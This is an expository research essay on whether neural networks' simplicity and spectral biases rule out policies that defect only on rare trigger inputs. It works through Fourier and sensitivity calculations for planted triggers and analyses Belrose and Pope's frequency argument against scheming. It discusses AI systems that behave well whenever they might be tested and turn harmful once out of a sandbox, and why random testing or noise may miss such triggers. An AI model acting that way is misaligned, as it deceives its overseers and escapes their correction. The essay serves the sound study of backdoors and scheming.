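# Rare triggers and simplicity bias: what sensitivity and frequency measures say about policies that defect only on rare inputs

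## The argument that smooth networks will not hide a trigger

In machine learning, a policy is a function from inputs to actions. A chess program's policy maps a position to a move, and a language model's policy maps the text it has received so far to the text it produces next. Two different policies can agree on almost every input. One worry about advanced AI is that a policy could match one that always behaves well except on a small set of inputs, where it does something harmful.

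The *trigger*, $T$, is the small set of inputs on which a policy departs from its usual behaviour. The *baseline policy*, $b$, is the well-behaved policy that it matches on all other inputs. If $d$ is the harmful behaviour, the triggered policy outputs $d(x)$ when the input $x$ is in $T$, and $b(x)$ otherwise. The *trigger probability*, $p$, is the share of inputs that fall in $T$ under a given distribution. That distribution must be reported with $p$ because the same trigger can be rare in one setting and common in another. For example, a mention of the year 2031 might be absent from a model's training data but present in half its conversations a few years later.

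A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants in a model on purpose. It is more disputed whether ordinary training could produce a trigger that nobody intended, through a *hidden conditional goal*, which is a goal that produces good behaviour until some condition holds and bad behaviour afterwards. In the usual story, an AI has aims that its developers would correct if they saw them, so it behaves well whenever it might be in a test and acts on its own aims once it judges that it is out of the test and could succeed. Writers on AI safety call this plan *scheming* and the switch a *treacherous turn*.

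Testers cannot try every input, so a rare trigger can go undetected however much ordinary testing they do. People have therefore looked for general facts about which functions training tends to produce, hoping that policies with hidden triggers are not among them.

### More than one kind of simplicity

A large network can fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, and training is more likely to produce some of these fits than others. A complexity measure assigns each function a number, and a *simplicity bias* is the tendency of a training process to produce functions that score low on some complexity measure. There are many such measures. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) mentions Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and frequency, compressibility and sensitivity as approximations to it.

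Program length and sensitivity to small input changes can give very different measures of the same function's complexity. For inputs of 1,000 bits, the parity function reports whether the number of "on" bits is odd. One line of code computes it, but its sensitivity is as high as possible because flipping any bit of any input changes the answer. Another function might read only the first ten bits and look up its answer in an arbitrary table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries. Most such tables have no description much shorter than the table itself, so the function typically takes roughly 1,000 bits to state. Yet at most ten of the 1,000 possible single-bit changes to any input can affect its output. A proof that training favours functions of low sensitivity therefore establishes nothing about program length without a further proof linking the two.

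Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had the same difficulty with real networks. *Neural Redshift* had studied untrained networks with random weights, measuring complexity by spectral analysis (splitting a function into slow and fast waves) and by how well a compression algorithm shrinks the function's outputs. The EleutherAI team looked for the same patterns using local volume, which is roughly how much room there is to disturb a network's weights before its outputs change noticeably. A smaller volume is supposed to mean a more complex function. They varied depth, weight scale and activation function (the nonlinear operation inside each unit), with 100 random seeds for each set-up. Deeper networks and networks with larger weights should have had smaller volumes, but they did not. When the team trained networks on modular addition, volumes generally fell, but architectures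 with similar volumes still learned differently.

The team concluded that a single measure is unlikely to capture a network's biases. A null result on small networks might also come from errors in the volume estimator, so this is not strong evidence that the measures diverge. Still, a published pattern clearly failed to carry over when a different measure was used.

### The frequency argument

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) is the best-known attempt to use a simplicity bias to argue against hidden conditional goals. Its main target was a different argument, which Joe Carlsmith had examined at length in a report on scheming. According to this argument, a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme and so score well in training, while the goals that make an AI score well without scheming are much more specific. Because there are "more"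 schemers, we should expect training to find one.

Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else. One of their examples is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most of the others wrong. The network generalised anyway, so training does not select among the functions that fit with equal probability.

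The essay then takes up the claim that schemers might be favoured because their goals can be simpler. Belrose and Pope objected that "simplicity" is highly ambiguous here, and wanted evidence about the biases of actual neural networks instead. Carlsmith also calls discussions of the topic "often problematically vague". Belrose wrote elsewhere about researching the sense in which networks favour "simple" functions, and expected it to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

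The essay's evidence is brief. One argument is that deep networks act like ensembles of shallower ones, and chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to fit into a shallow network. Another is the frequency argument, which takes up two sentences. Networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, which the essay explains as functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change. But scheming requires an AI to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it is outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and could escape.

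Written out as premises, with the links that the essay leaves to the reader, the argument is:

1. Networks have a bias toward low-frequency functions, meaning functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change.
2. A scheming policy switches from good behaviour to bad in response to subtle cues.
3. A subtle cue is a small change in the input, so a scheming policy changes sharply somewhere.
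4. A policy that changes sharply somewhere is a high-frequency function. **(The step in doubt.)**
5. Networks therefore have a bias against scheming policies.

The weak step in the argument is from "changes sharply somewhere" to "is a high-frequency function". A policy changes sharply somewhere if at least one pair of similar inputs gets very different outputs. Frequency, in the technical sense, describes the whole function. It is measured by writing the function as a sum of slow and fast components and calculating how much of its total size comes from the fast ones. A policy that is constant on all but a millionth of its inputs has a sharp edge, but it is far from obvious that the edge contributes much to the total.

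The essay's gloss, "outputs change little as inputs change", could mean that outputs change little around a typical input, or that they don't change sharply at any input. On the strict reading, a scheming policy is certainly not low-frequency, but the opening premise then requires evidence that networks avoid even one sharp jump. On the typical-input reading, the premise is much easier to support, but a policy with a rare trigger may easily count as low-frequency. The argument works only if networks have the bias and scheming policies violate it under the same reading.

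The argument would also rule out functions that networks can learn. In the essay's own example of successful learning, a network learned to add two numbers from fewer than a thousand examples, even though changing any one digit of either number changes the correct sum. Training rewarded the network directly for correct sums, and a hidden trigger presumably gets no such direct reward. Still, sharp dependence on a small part of the input cannot be enough on its own to stop a network from learning a function.

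None of this affects the rest of the essay. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They base that estimate mostly on the failure of the counting argument and related arguments, and use the frequency argument as supporting evidence.

### Replies, and a sequel that did not come

Much of the discussion under the essay concerned description length, in particular whether we can learn anything about neural networks by reasoning about short computer programs. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the Sleeper Agents experiments with deliberately planted triggers, distrusted talk of simplicity with no mathematics behind it. Belrose answered that the literature on spectral bias is "quite rigorous" and rests on facts about how network architectures work. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first or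 to prefer them. Belrose also pointed to the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical account of which functions a very wide network is likely to compute while its weights are still random. Under weak assumptions, lower-frequency functions are more likely in this account.

This is a fair defence of the opening premise, but it does not support the step in doubt. A rigorous theorem about frequency applies to scheming only if scheming policies are high-frequency. Hubinger made a similar point in the same discussion. He welcomed arguments that start from a realistic account of what networks favour, but thought it "quite tricky" to connect such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception.

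Carlsmith instead replied by asking in what sense a schemer, which pursues the same goal throughout, would violate the standard if training prefers models that behave similarly during training and afterwards. Its actions change completely at the trigger while its goal stays the same. The frequency argument can answer this in part, because frequency is a property of outputs, so the relevant description is the one based on actions. But its defenders must then show by calculation that a triggered policy's outputs are high-frequency.

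An introductory article on inductive bias for newcomers to AI safety later repeated the argument. It described the treacherous turn as high-frequency because behaviour shifts between the training and test distributions. This differs slightly from the original claim, which concerned subtle cues and hence neighbouring inputs. A commenter on the article wrote that calling deception high-frequency seemed "too vague". The commenter argued that frequency is quite a low-level concept, and that there is no obvious way to build a high-level concept out of low-frequency pieces and then judge whether the result is low-frequency. The same commenter found the opposing claim, that maximising a utility function has a low description length, about as hand-wavy.

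In their February 2024 essay, Belrose and Pope said they would discuss the biases of network training in more detail in a future post. Belrose commented at the time that a post on the low-frequency bias and scheming would follow in a month or two. It seems never to have appeared. In April 2025, the essay was still the newest entry on Pope's list of posts.

Related research continued at EleutherAI, where Belrose was head of interpretability. The group hoped that local volume might help detect models with hidden strategies, which it thought would be more sensitive to small changes in their weights. EleutherAI tested this on a benchmark of models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. On average, the misaligned models were slightly less sensitive than the aligned ones, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Given this result and the earlier failure to reproduce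 the *Neural Redshift* patterns, the team had no plans to continue in that direction.

These results do not refute the frequency argument, because they come from disturbing a network's weights and the argument is about changes to its input. But they do mean that the follow-up research has not supplied the argument's missing step. Checking that step still requires working out how a triggered policy scores.

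### A policy small enough to calculate

Nobody can compute the frequency content of a large language model's behaviour over all possible texts, but we can compute every quantity in the dispute exactly for a small enough policy.

Let the input be a string of 1,000 bits. The policy has two possible outputs, "cooperate" and "defect", and it cooperates unless 20 named bits are all on. One can think of each named bit as recording whether some cue is present: this one for a live internet connection, that one for the absence of a supervisor, and so on. The baseline policy is the one that always cooperates. If every string of 1,000 bits is equally likely, each named bit is on half the time, independently of the others, and the trigger probability is

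$$p = 2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The trigger is rare as a share of all inputs, but it still contains $2^{980}$ strings, or about $10^{295}$, because the other 980 bits can take any values. The policy also changes sharply at some inputs, which is the feature that Belrose and Pope emphasise. If 19 of the named bits are on and the last is off, the policy cooperates, and flipping that one bit out of a thousand makes it defect.

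The assumption that all strings are equally likely simplifies the calculations and is standard in the mathematics of functions on bits, but it does not describe the inputs that a deployed system receives. In those inputs, cues tend to occur together, and some are present nearly all the time. If each of the 20 bits were on 90% of the time, still independently, the trigger probability would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If all 20 switched on at deployment and stayed on, $p$ would then be 1 for the same policy.

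## Average sensitivity and Fourier weight of a rare trigger

When inputs are strings of bits, the claim that outputs change little around a typical input has an exact form. Take one input, flip its bits one at a time, and count the flips that change the output. That count is the function's *sensitivity* at the input. *Average sensitivity* is the mean of the count over all inputs, with every input equally likely. If $x^{\oplus i}$ stands for the input $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped, the average sensitivity of a function $f$ on $n$ bits is

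$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the *influence* of one bit, the probability that flipping it changes the output at a random input. O'Donnell (2021) therefore calls the sum *total influence* in the graduate textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. Researchers sometimes drop the word "average". In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) define "sensitivity" as this mean, and low sensitivity in that sense puts no useful limit on the sensitivity at any particular input.

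Average sensitivity runs from 0 to $n$. Constant functions score 0, a function that copies one of its bits scores 1, and parity scores $n$. The majority function, which returns whether more bits are on than off, scores roughly $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or about 25 for 1,001 bits.

Majority's average sensitivity comes entirely from the about 5% of inputs that are split 501 to 500. The sensitivity is 501 at those inputs and 0 at all others. (*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives the sensitivity at near-tied inputs as $n$, but the right figure is about half that, because flipping a bit on the losing side only widens the lead.) A rare trigger's sensitivity is also distributed unevenly, with far fewer sensitive inputs.

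### Counting the inputs

Suppose the policy defects only when $k$ named bits are all on, with $k = 20$ in the running example. When all $k$ bits are on, flipping any one of them restores cooperation, and flipping any other bit has no effect. When exactly one named bit is off, only turning it on changes the policy's action. When two or more are off, no single flip changes the action.

| Named bits that are on | Share of inputs | Sensitivity | Contribution to the average |
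|---|---|---|---|
| All $k$ | $2^{-k}$ | $k$ | $k2^{-k}$ |
| All but one | $k2^{-k}$ | 1 | $k2^{-k}$ |
| Fewer | the rest | 0 | 0 |

Adding the contributions gives

$$I[f] = k2^{-k} + k2^{-k} = k2^{1-k}.$$

With $k = 20$, the average sensitivity is 20/524,288, or about 0.00004. The 980 unnamed bits add nothing. Flipping a random one of the 1,000 bits in a random string therefore has about a 1 in 26 million chance of changing the triggered policy's behaviour. A policy that defects whenever one particular bit is on has an average sensitivity of 1, about 26,000 times as much.

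Average sensitivity falls as the trigger depends on more bits, from about 0.02 with 10 bits to about 0.00000006 with 30, because each extra condition makes the policy closer to constant. Taken literally, a bias toward low average sensitivity would therefore favor a trigger with 30 conditions over one with 10, which is odd for a measure meant to capture a preference for simple policies.

Robustness to noise does not rule out a trigger either. Suppose noise flips each input bit independently with some small probability. Peters and colleagues use the standard inequality that the chance of the noise changing the output is at most the flip probability times the average sensitivity. If noise flips 1% of bits, the running example changes its behaviour on fewer than one in 2.6 million random inputs, so a tester who corrupted inputs at random would almost never see a change.

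All these figures assume uniformly random strings. If each named bit is instead on with probability $q$, still independently, all of them are on in a share $q^k$ of inputs, and exactly one is off in a share $k(1-q)q^{k-1}$. The average sensitivity becomes

$$k \cdot q^k + 1 \cdot k(1-q)q^{k-1} = kq^{k-1}.$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is 0.00004, as before, but at $q = 0.9$ it is about 2.7. The policy is the same, but its average sensitivity is about 70,000 times higher because the new distribution makes it far more likely that flipping one bit of an input will switch the trigger on or off. We therefore can't rely on a low score on uniform strings for inputs in which the cues are common.

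### Other triggers and other baselines

Triggers other than a conjunction of 20 bits can also have a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. To analyze them all, we can treat the $2^n$ strings as corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. If the baseline is constant, each edge between a trigger string and a non-trigger string adds 1 to the sensitivity at both of its ends, so average sensitivity depends only on the number of these edges.

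A small set of corners cannot keep many of its edges inside itself. On average, a member of a set of $M$ corners has at most $\log_2 M$ neighbours in the set. The trigger has $p2^n$ members and each has $n$ edges, so on average at least $n - \log_2(p2^n) = \log_2(1/p)$ edges per member must lead out. Counting both ends of each edge gives, for $p$ up to one half,

$$I[f] \geq 2p\log_2(1/p).$$

This is the edge-isoperimetric inequality, which O'Donnell credits to a 1964 proof by Harper. Conjunctions satisfy it with equality, so the running example has the lowest average sensitivity possible for a trigger of its probability on a constant baseline.

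For the upper bound, each trigger input has at most $n$ edges leading out, so $I[f] \leq 2np$, which is about 0.0019 for the running example's $n$ and $p$. Some triggers reach this bound. One is the *block-parity trigger*, which divides the 1,000 bits into 20 blocks of 50 and makes the policy defect only when every block contains an even number of "on" bits. Each block is even half the time, so $p$ is again $2^{-20}$. Flipping any bit of a trigger input makes one block odd and restores cooperation, so all 1,000 edges lead out. The average sensitivity is fifty times that of the conjunction, but only about a five-hundredth of that of a policy that copies one bit.

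A useful policy is not constant, of course. Let the baseline $b$ be any function with two outputs, and let $f$ match it outside the trigger. A flip can matter for one of the two policies and not for the other only if the input is in the trigger before the flip or after it. Each of those cases covers a share $p$ of inputs for each of the $n$ bits, so

$$\left|I[f] - I[b]\right| \leq 2np.$$

The bound also holds for graded outputs. Hahn and Rofin extend average sensitivity to real-valued functions by replacing each yes-or-no count with a quarter of the squared change in output. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, each flip still contributes at most 1, so the same argument applies. The bound loosens as inputs get longer. It drops below 1 only when $p$ is under $1/(2n)$, which is 1 in 2,000 here. Input length makes no difference for the conjunction on a constant baseline.

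The trigger can also lower average sensitivity. Suppose the right action depends on the parity of the 980 unnamed bits and the baseline always gets it right, so its average sensitivity is 980. If a trigger then makes the policy defect whenever the 20 named bits are all on, the 980 unnamed bits no longer affect the output inside the trigger, and flipping a named bit there changes the output only half the time. The average falls by $960/2^{20}$, or about 0.0009. Something like this can happen whenever the harmful behaviour is much cruder than the good behaviour it replaces, and a bias toward low average sensitivity would then very slightly favour the policy with the trigger.

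### The policy as a sum of parities

The frequency argument concerns frequency, not sensitivity, so the next step is to break the policy into slow and fast components. For bit strings the components are parities. Write +1 for "cooperate" and −1 for "defect", and let $x_i$ be −1 if bit $i$ is on and +1 if it is off. For a set $S$ of bits, the product of the $x_i$ in $S$ is then +1 when an even number of them are on and −1 when an odd number are. Every function on bit strings is a sum of such products in exactly one way:

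$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

This sum is the *Fourier expansion* of $f$, and the numbers $\hat{f}(S)$ are its coefficients. O'Donnell's first example happens to be a triggered policy with two named bits. It outputs −1 only when both are on, and its expansion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2.$$

With both bits on, each $x_i$ is −1 and the terms add up to −1. For any other setting they add up to +1.

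The size of $S$ corresponds to frequency. Flipping any one bit in $S$ changes the parity, so a parity on 900 bits changes under 900 of the possible flips, compared with two for a parity on two bits. The *degree* of a function is the size of the largest set $S$ with a non-zero coefficient.

The *Fourier weight* on a set is the square of its coefficient. For a function with outputs ±1, the weights add up to 1 (Parseval's theorem). The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012), which share the textbook's title, treat the weights as a probability distribution over sets of bits and group them by the size of the set. The weight on the empty set is the square of the function's mean output. The remaining weights add up to the function's variance, which is $4p(1-p)$ for a trigger of probability $p$ on a constant baseline.

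Average sensitivity is a weighted sum of the same quantities:

$$I[f] = \sum_{S} |S|\,\hat{f}(S)^2.$$

Average sensitivity is the mean degree of the function's Fourier weight, with the constant part counted as degree 0. A policy can have low average sensitivity because all its components have low degree, or because its high-degree components have very little weight.

For the conjunction, we can write out every coefficient. Let $K$ be the set of named bits. The function that equals 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere is

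$$1_T(x) = \prod_{i \in K} \frac{1 - x_i}{2},$$

because each factor is 1 if its bit is on and 0 if it is off. Multiplying out gives one term for each subset of $K$, which makes $2^k$ terms, each with a coefficient of size $2^{-k}$. The policy itself is $f = 1 - 2 \cdot 1_T$. Its constant coefficient is $1 - 2^{1-k}$, and every other coefficient that is not zero has size $2^{1-k}$. There are $\binom{k}{j}$ subsets of size $j$, so the weight at degree $j$, for $j$ from 1 to $k$, is

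$$W^j[f] = \binom{k}{j} 4^{1-k} = 4p \cdot \frac{\binom{k}{j}}{2^k}.$$

The fraction on the right is the probability of getting $j$ heads in $k$ tosses of a fair coin, so the trigger's weight has the shape of a binomial distribution centred on $k/2$. Multiplying the total weight of about $4p$ by the mean degree $k/2$ gives $2kp$, which matches the $k2^{1-k}$ from the count of inputs.

### High-frequency but tiny

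In the running example, the non-constant weight is about 0.0000038, and the constant component has the rest. Measured by the share of its weight on high-frequency components, this policy is among the lowest-frequency functions, even though flipping a single bit changes its output sharply at some inputs.

The tiny non-constant part of the weight is mostly at the middle degrees, with about 74% at degrees 8 to 12 and only 2% at degree 5 or below. The twenty single-bit terms, the lowest-frequency components after the constant, together have about 0.002% of it.

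The same holds for rare triggers that are not conjunctions. O'Donnell shows that a function which is 1 on a small share $\alpha$ of inputs and 0 elsewhere has nearly all its Fourier weight above degree $\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2(1/\alpha)$. Of the total weight $\alpha$, at most $\alpha^{1.1}$ is at or below that degree. With $\alpha = 2^{-20}$, the cut-off is degree 5, and at most a quarter of the weight is at or below it. The proof also works for functions that take the values −1, 0 and 1, so it applies to half the difference between a triggered policy and any baseline with two outputs, which is zero except on the trigger. For any trigger this rare, at least three-quarters of the Fourier weight of that difference is therefore above degree 5.

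The intuition that a switch on subtle cues is high-frequency is partly right. If the trigger is rare, the change from the baseline must be mostly high-frequency. But rarity also makes the change small, so the whole policy need not be high-frequency.

If the baseline already has some high-degree weight, the trigger's components can add to the baseline's or cancel them, so the weight can change by more than $4p$. But by Parseval's theorem, the squared size of the change to the policy is $4p$, so the square root of the weight above any chosen degree changes by at most $2\sqrt{p}$, about 0.002 here. For example, if 1% of a baseline's weight is above degree 50, the triggered policy has at most 1.04% there.

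Whether the absolute or the relative figure matters depends on how the bias works. If training penalises a policy's total high-frequency weight, the penalty here is almost zero. If training instead learns a function's low-degree components first, it would learn the trigger's contribution late or never. The second possibility is more favourable to the frequency argument, but it requires a claim about the order in which networks learn components, and that claim doesn't follow from a policy having little high-frequency weight.

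### Measures that do not shrink with the trigger

Some properties of the Fourier expansion do not depend on the size of the coefficients, and others are sums of the unsquared coefficients. Neither kind vanishes as the trigger becomes rarer.

The conjunction's expansion includes the product of all $k$ named bits, so its degree is $k$, or 20 in the running example. By a lemma from O'Donnell, a function of degree at most $d$ that is not zero everywhere is non-zero on at least a share $2^{-d}$ of inputs. Applied to $1_T$, this means that every trigger of probability $p$ has degree at least $\log_2(1/p)$. This minimum degree rises as triggers get rarer, whereas average sensitivity falls.

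The sum of the absolute values of the coefficients does not shrink either. For the conjunction it is

$$\left(1 - 2^{1-k}\right) + \left(2^k - 1\right)2^{1-k} = 3 - 4p,$$

so just under 3, compared with 1 for the constant policy. No trigger on that baseline can score lower. At an input in the trigger the policy's value is −1, while the constant term is almost +1. The remaining terms must add up to about −2 at that input, and their absolute values must therefore add up to at least that much.

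The number of non-zero Fourier coefficients grows as the trigger gets rarer. The conjunction has $2^k$ of them. More generally, an uncertainty principle in O'Donnell's book states that the fraction of inputs where a function is non-zero, multiplied by the number of its non-zero Fourier coefficients, is at least 1. A trigger of probability $p$ therefore has at least $1/p$ non-zero coefficients.

| Policy on 1,000 bits | Average sensitivity | Non-constant weight | Degree | Sum of absolute coefficients | Non-zero coefficients |
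|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects when one given bit is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running example | 0.00004 | 0.000004 | 20 | about 3 | 1,048,576 |
| Block-parity trigger | 0.0019 | 0.000004 | 1,000 | about 3 | 1,048,576 |
| Defects when an odd number of bits are on | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Full parity, in the last row, has the highest possible average sensitivity and degree, but it ties with the constant policy in the last two columns because each has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient. A bias toward few non-zero coefficients would therefore strongly disfavor the running example but would not disfavor parity at all.

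These measures also stop distinguishing the two policies once the baseline is complicated. If the baseline's degree is below 20, adding a trigger with $p = 2^{-20}$ must raise the degree to at least 20. But the majority function on 1,001 bits already has degree 1,001, the maximum for a function on that many bits, so no trigger can raise it. Half of all its possible coefficients are also non-zero. Even an ordinary policy that weighs many considerations against each other may already have a degree that no trigger can raise.

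### Theorems that hold up to an error

Several well-known theorems constrain the structure of functions with low average sensitivity. Each allows some error, and a rare trigger fits within that allowance, so the theorems don't rule out hidden conditions that are rarely met, although they may seem to.

One of them concerns *low-degree concentration*. For any function with outputs ±1 and any error $\varepsilon$, at most $\varepsilon$ of the function's weight lies above degree $I[f]/\varepsilon$. If more weight lay above that degree, the mean degree would exceed $I[f]$, but the mean degree equals $I[f]$. In the running example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ puts the cut-off at degree 0.004, so at most 1% of the policy's weight is on non-constant terms. The same is true of the policy that always cooperates. The theorem is informative about the trigger only if $\varepsilon$ is below the trigger's weight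 of $4p$. At $\varepsilon = 4p$ the cut-off is already degree 10.

Estimates for real language models are far less precise. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses a version of the expansion for real-valued inputs to bound the weight at degrees of about 15 and above for four models. Its tightest bounds range from 0.0005 to 0.02. The running example has about 0.00000008 of its weight at those degrees, so a trigger like it could be present or absent without affecting the bound.

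Haris and colleagues consider average sensitivity a poor measure of simplicity for other reasons, including that it does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs. They propose *noise stability* instead, which measures how well a function's output on an input agrees with its output on a copy with noise added to every coordinate at once. For outputs of ±1, this is the probability that the two outputs agree minus the probability that they disagree. This measure does not help with rare triggers either. On a constant baseline, the outputs can disagree only if the input or its noisy copy is in the trigger. This has probability at most $2p$ when both have the same distribution, so the trigger lowers noise stability by at most $4p$, however jagged it is. On any other baseline with two outputs, the trigger changes noise stability by at most $4p$ in either direction.

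Guarantees about learning have the same gap. O'Donnell uses low-degree concentration to show that an algorithm can learn any function with average sensitivity at most $t$ from random examples in time $n^{O(t/\varepsilon)}$, producing a function that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the algorithm succeeds if it returns "always cooperate" when the target is the running example, or the running example when the target is "always cooperate".

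A *junta* is a function that depends on only a few of its input bits. *Friedgut's junta theorem*, in the form that Haris and colleagues state, guarantees that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a junta that agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs and depends on at most $2^{O(I[f]/\varepsilon)}$ bits. The inputs where the two disagree can include a rare trigger, so the theorem does not show that a policy with low average sensitivity reads only a few cues that someone could list and check.

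But it is the junta that depends on only a few cues, and the policy can differ from the junta on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Suppose the baseline reads ten bits and the trigger depends on twenty others. The baseline is then a junta that satisfies the theorem for any $\varepsilon$ of at least $p$, and someone who examined only its ten bits would miss the twenty that the trigger depends on. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't help. If the policy has an average sensitivity of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is below $p$, the ratio $I[f]/\varepsilon$ is more than a million. The theorem then allows the junta to depend on a number of bits that is exponential in a million, far more than the 1,000 bits in the input.

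An exact version, with no error allowance, requires a bound on degree. O'Donnell proves that a function with outputs ±1 and degree at most $d$ depends on at most $d2^{d-1}$ bits, which is 80 bits for degree 5. By the lemma about degree, two different policies of degree at most 5 must disagree on at least 1 input in 32. If training could produce only policies of degree 5 or less, it could not produce both a baseline and a copy of it with a trigger as rare as the running example's. A proof that training leaves only a hundred-thousandth of a policy's Fourier weight above degree 5 would not rule out such a trigger, because the running example has less than half that much weight above degree 5.

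## Spectral bias with continuous inputs: rare is not the same as sharp

The calculations so far used strings of bits as inputs. Image classifiers take real numbers as input, and a language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of real numbers. Most theorems on spectral bias concern inputs of this kind. A low-frequency function of such inputs changes slowly as the input moves, and a high-frequency one oscillates over short distances.

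Many of these theorems describe the order in which training fits a function's components, typically low-frequency ones first. This order matters here because a rare trigger adds only a small term to a policy, and that term is mostly high-frequency.

Two groups reported such an ordering at about the same time. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found the same ordering and used it to explain why networks generalise badly on parity, whose weight is all at high frequency.

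### Learning rates in the kernel model

The usual explanation relies on the *neural tangent kernel*. Suppose training takes a small step to correct the output at input $x'$. The output at another input $x$ also moves, by an amount proportional to

$$k(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where the $\theta_j$ are the network's weights. In an ordinary network this kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights, it stays fixed, and we can solve the training process exactly.

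The solution splits the error into the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, patterns of error that training shrinks without changing their shape. With squared-error loss, the error on the $i$-th pattern is

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

where $t$ is training time and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Halving the eigenvalue doubles the time needed. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training decomposes in this way, with a separate rate for each eigenfunction.

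If the training inputs are uniform on a sphere, the eigenfunctions are the sphere's natural waves. For ReLU networks on an $m$-dimensional sphere, the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency $\kappa$ shrinks like $\kappa^{-(m+1)}$. A wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn on a circle ($m = 1$), and about a thousand times as long on an ordinary sphere ($m = 2$). *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) shows that extra depth does not change the exponent. For the smoother activation functions GELU, SiLU and tanh, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of the frequency, so the spectral bias should be stronger.

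In this model, every component with a positive eigenvalue is eventually learned, so spectral bias affects only how long each one takes. The formula also describes progress towards a target that the training data contain.

How well the kernel account describes real networks is less clear. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for deep networks of finite width, but the proof requires the width to grow at least as the 24th power of the number of training examples, which is on the order of $10^{72}$ units per layer for a thousand examples. *Spectral methods*, a 2026 review, describes the kernel account as an explanation for certain situations.

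Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, also qualify the claim that models learn low frequencies first. They study models that add up fixed functions with trainable coefficients. Waves are generally not eigenfunctions of such a model, so errors at one frequency leak into others during training. A weak response at a high frequency can then mean that the model learns that frequency slowly or cannot represent it. Wang and Gu give conditions under which the model learns the lower of two frequencies first, and state that lower frequencies do not always converge faster.

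### A narrow bump

The simplest rare trigger on continuous inputs is a small ball. Let the inputs be uniform over a cube of side 1 in $m$ dimensions, and let the policy's output be a number. The trigger adds a bump to a constant baseline, 1 at the centre of the ball and falling in a straight line to 0 at distance $w$. The slope is $1/w$ inside the ball and 0 outside. The trigger probability $p$ is the ball's volume, a constant times $w^m$, so the average squared slope is

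$$p \cdot \frac{1}{w^2} \;\propto\; w^{m-2}.$$

This average is the continuous counterpart of average sensitivity.

| Dimensions | Radius $w$ | Trigger probability | Maximum slope | Average squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 10 | $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
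| 10 | 0.01 | $2.6 \times 10^{-20}$ | 100 | $2.6 \times 10^{-16}$ |

Narrowing the bump always raises the maximum slope, but its effect on the average squared slope depends on the number of dimensions. The average rises in one dimension and stays the same in two. In three or more, it falls to zero because the ball's volume shrinks faster than the squared slope grows. Networks with thousands of inputs fall in this last case, whereas pictures of spectral bias usually show a function of one input, where a narrow spike looks as complex as a function can be.

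Kernel theory has its own complexity measure, which is less forgiving. If $g_i$ is the size of a function's component on the $i$-th eigenfunction, its squared norm is

$$\|g\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Components that training fits slowly add more to the kernel's norm than equally large components that it fits quickly. This matters because, as Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) note in *Mind the spikes*, training a fixed kernel for long enough, starting from the zero function, leads to the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the data exactly.

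A bump with rounded corners has total weight of about $w^m$, mostly at frequencies around $1/w$. At those frequencies, a ReLU network's eigenvalues are about $w^{m+1}$. Dividing the weight by the eigenvalues gives a squared norm of order $1/w$ in any number of dimensions, so this measure does grow as the bump narrows.

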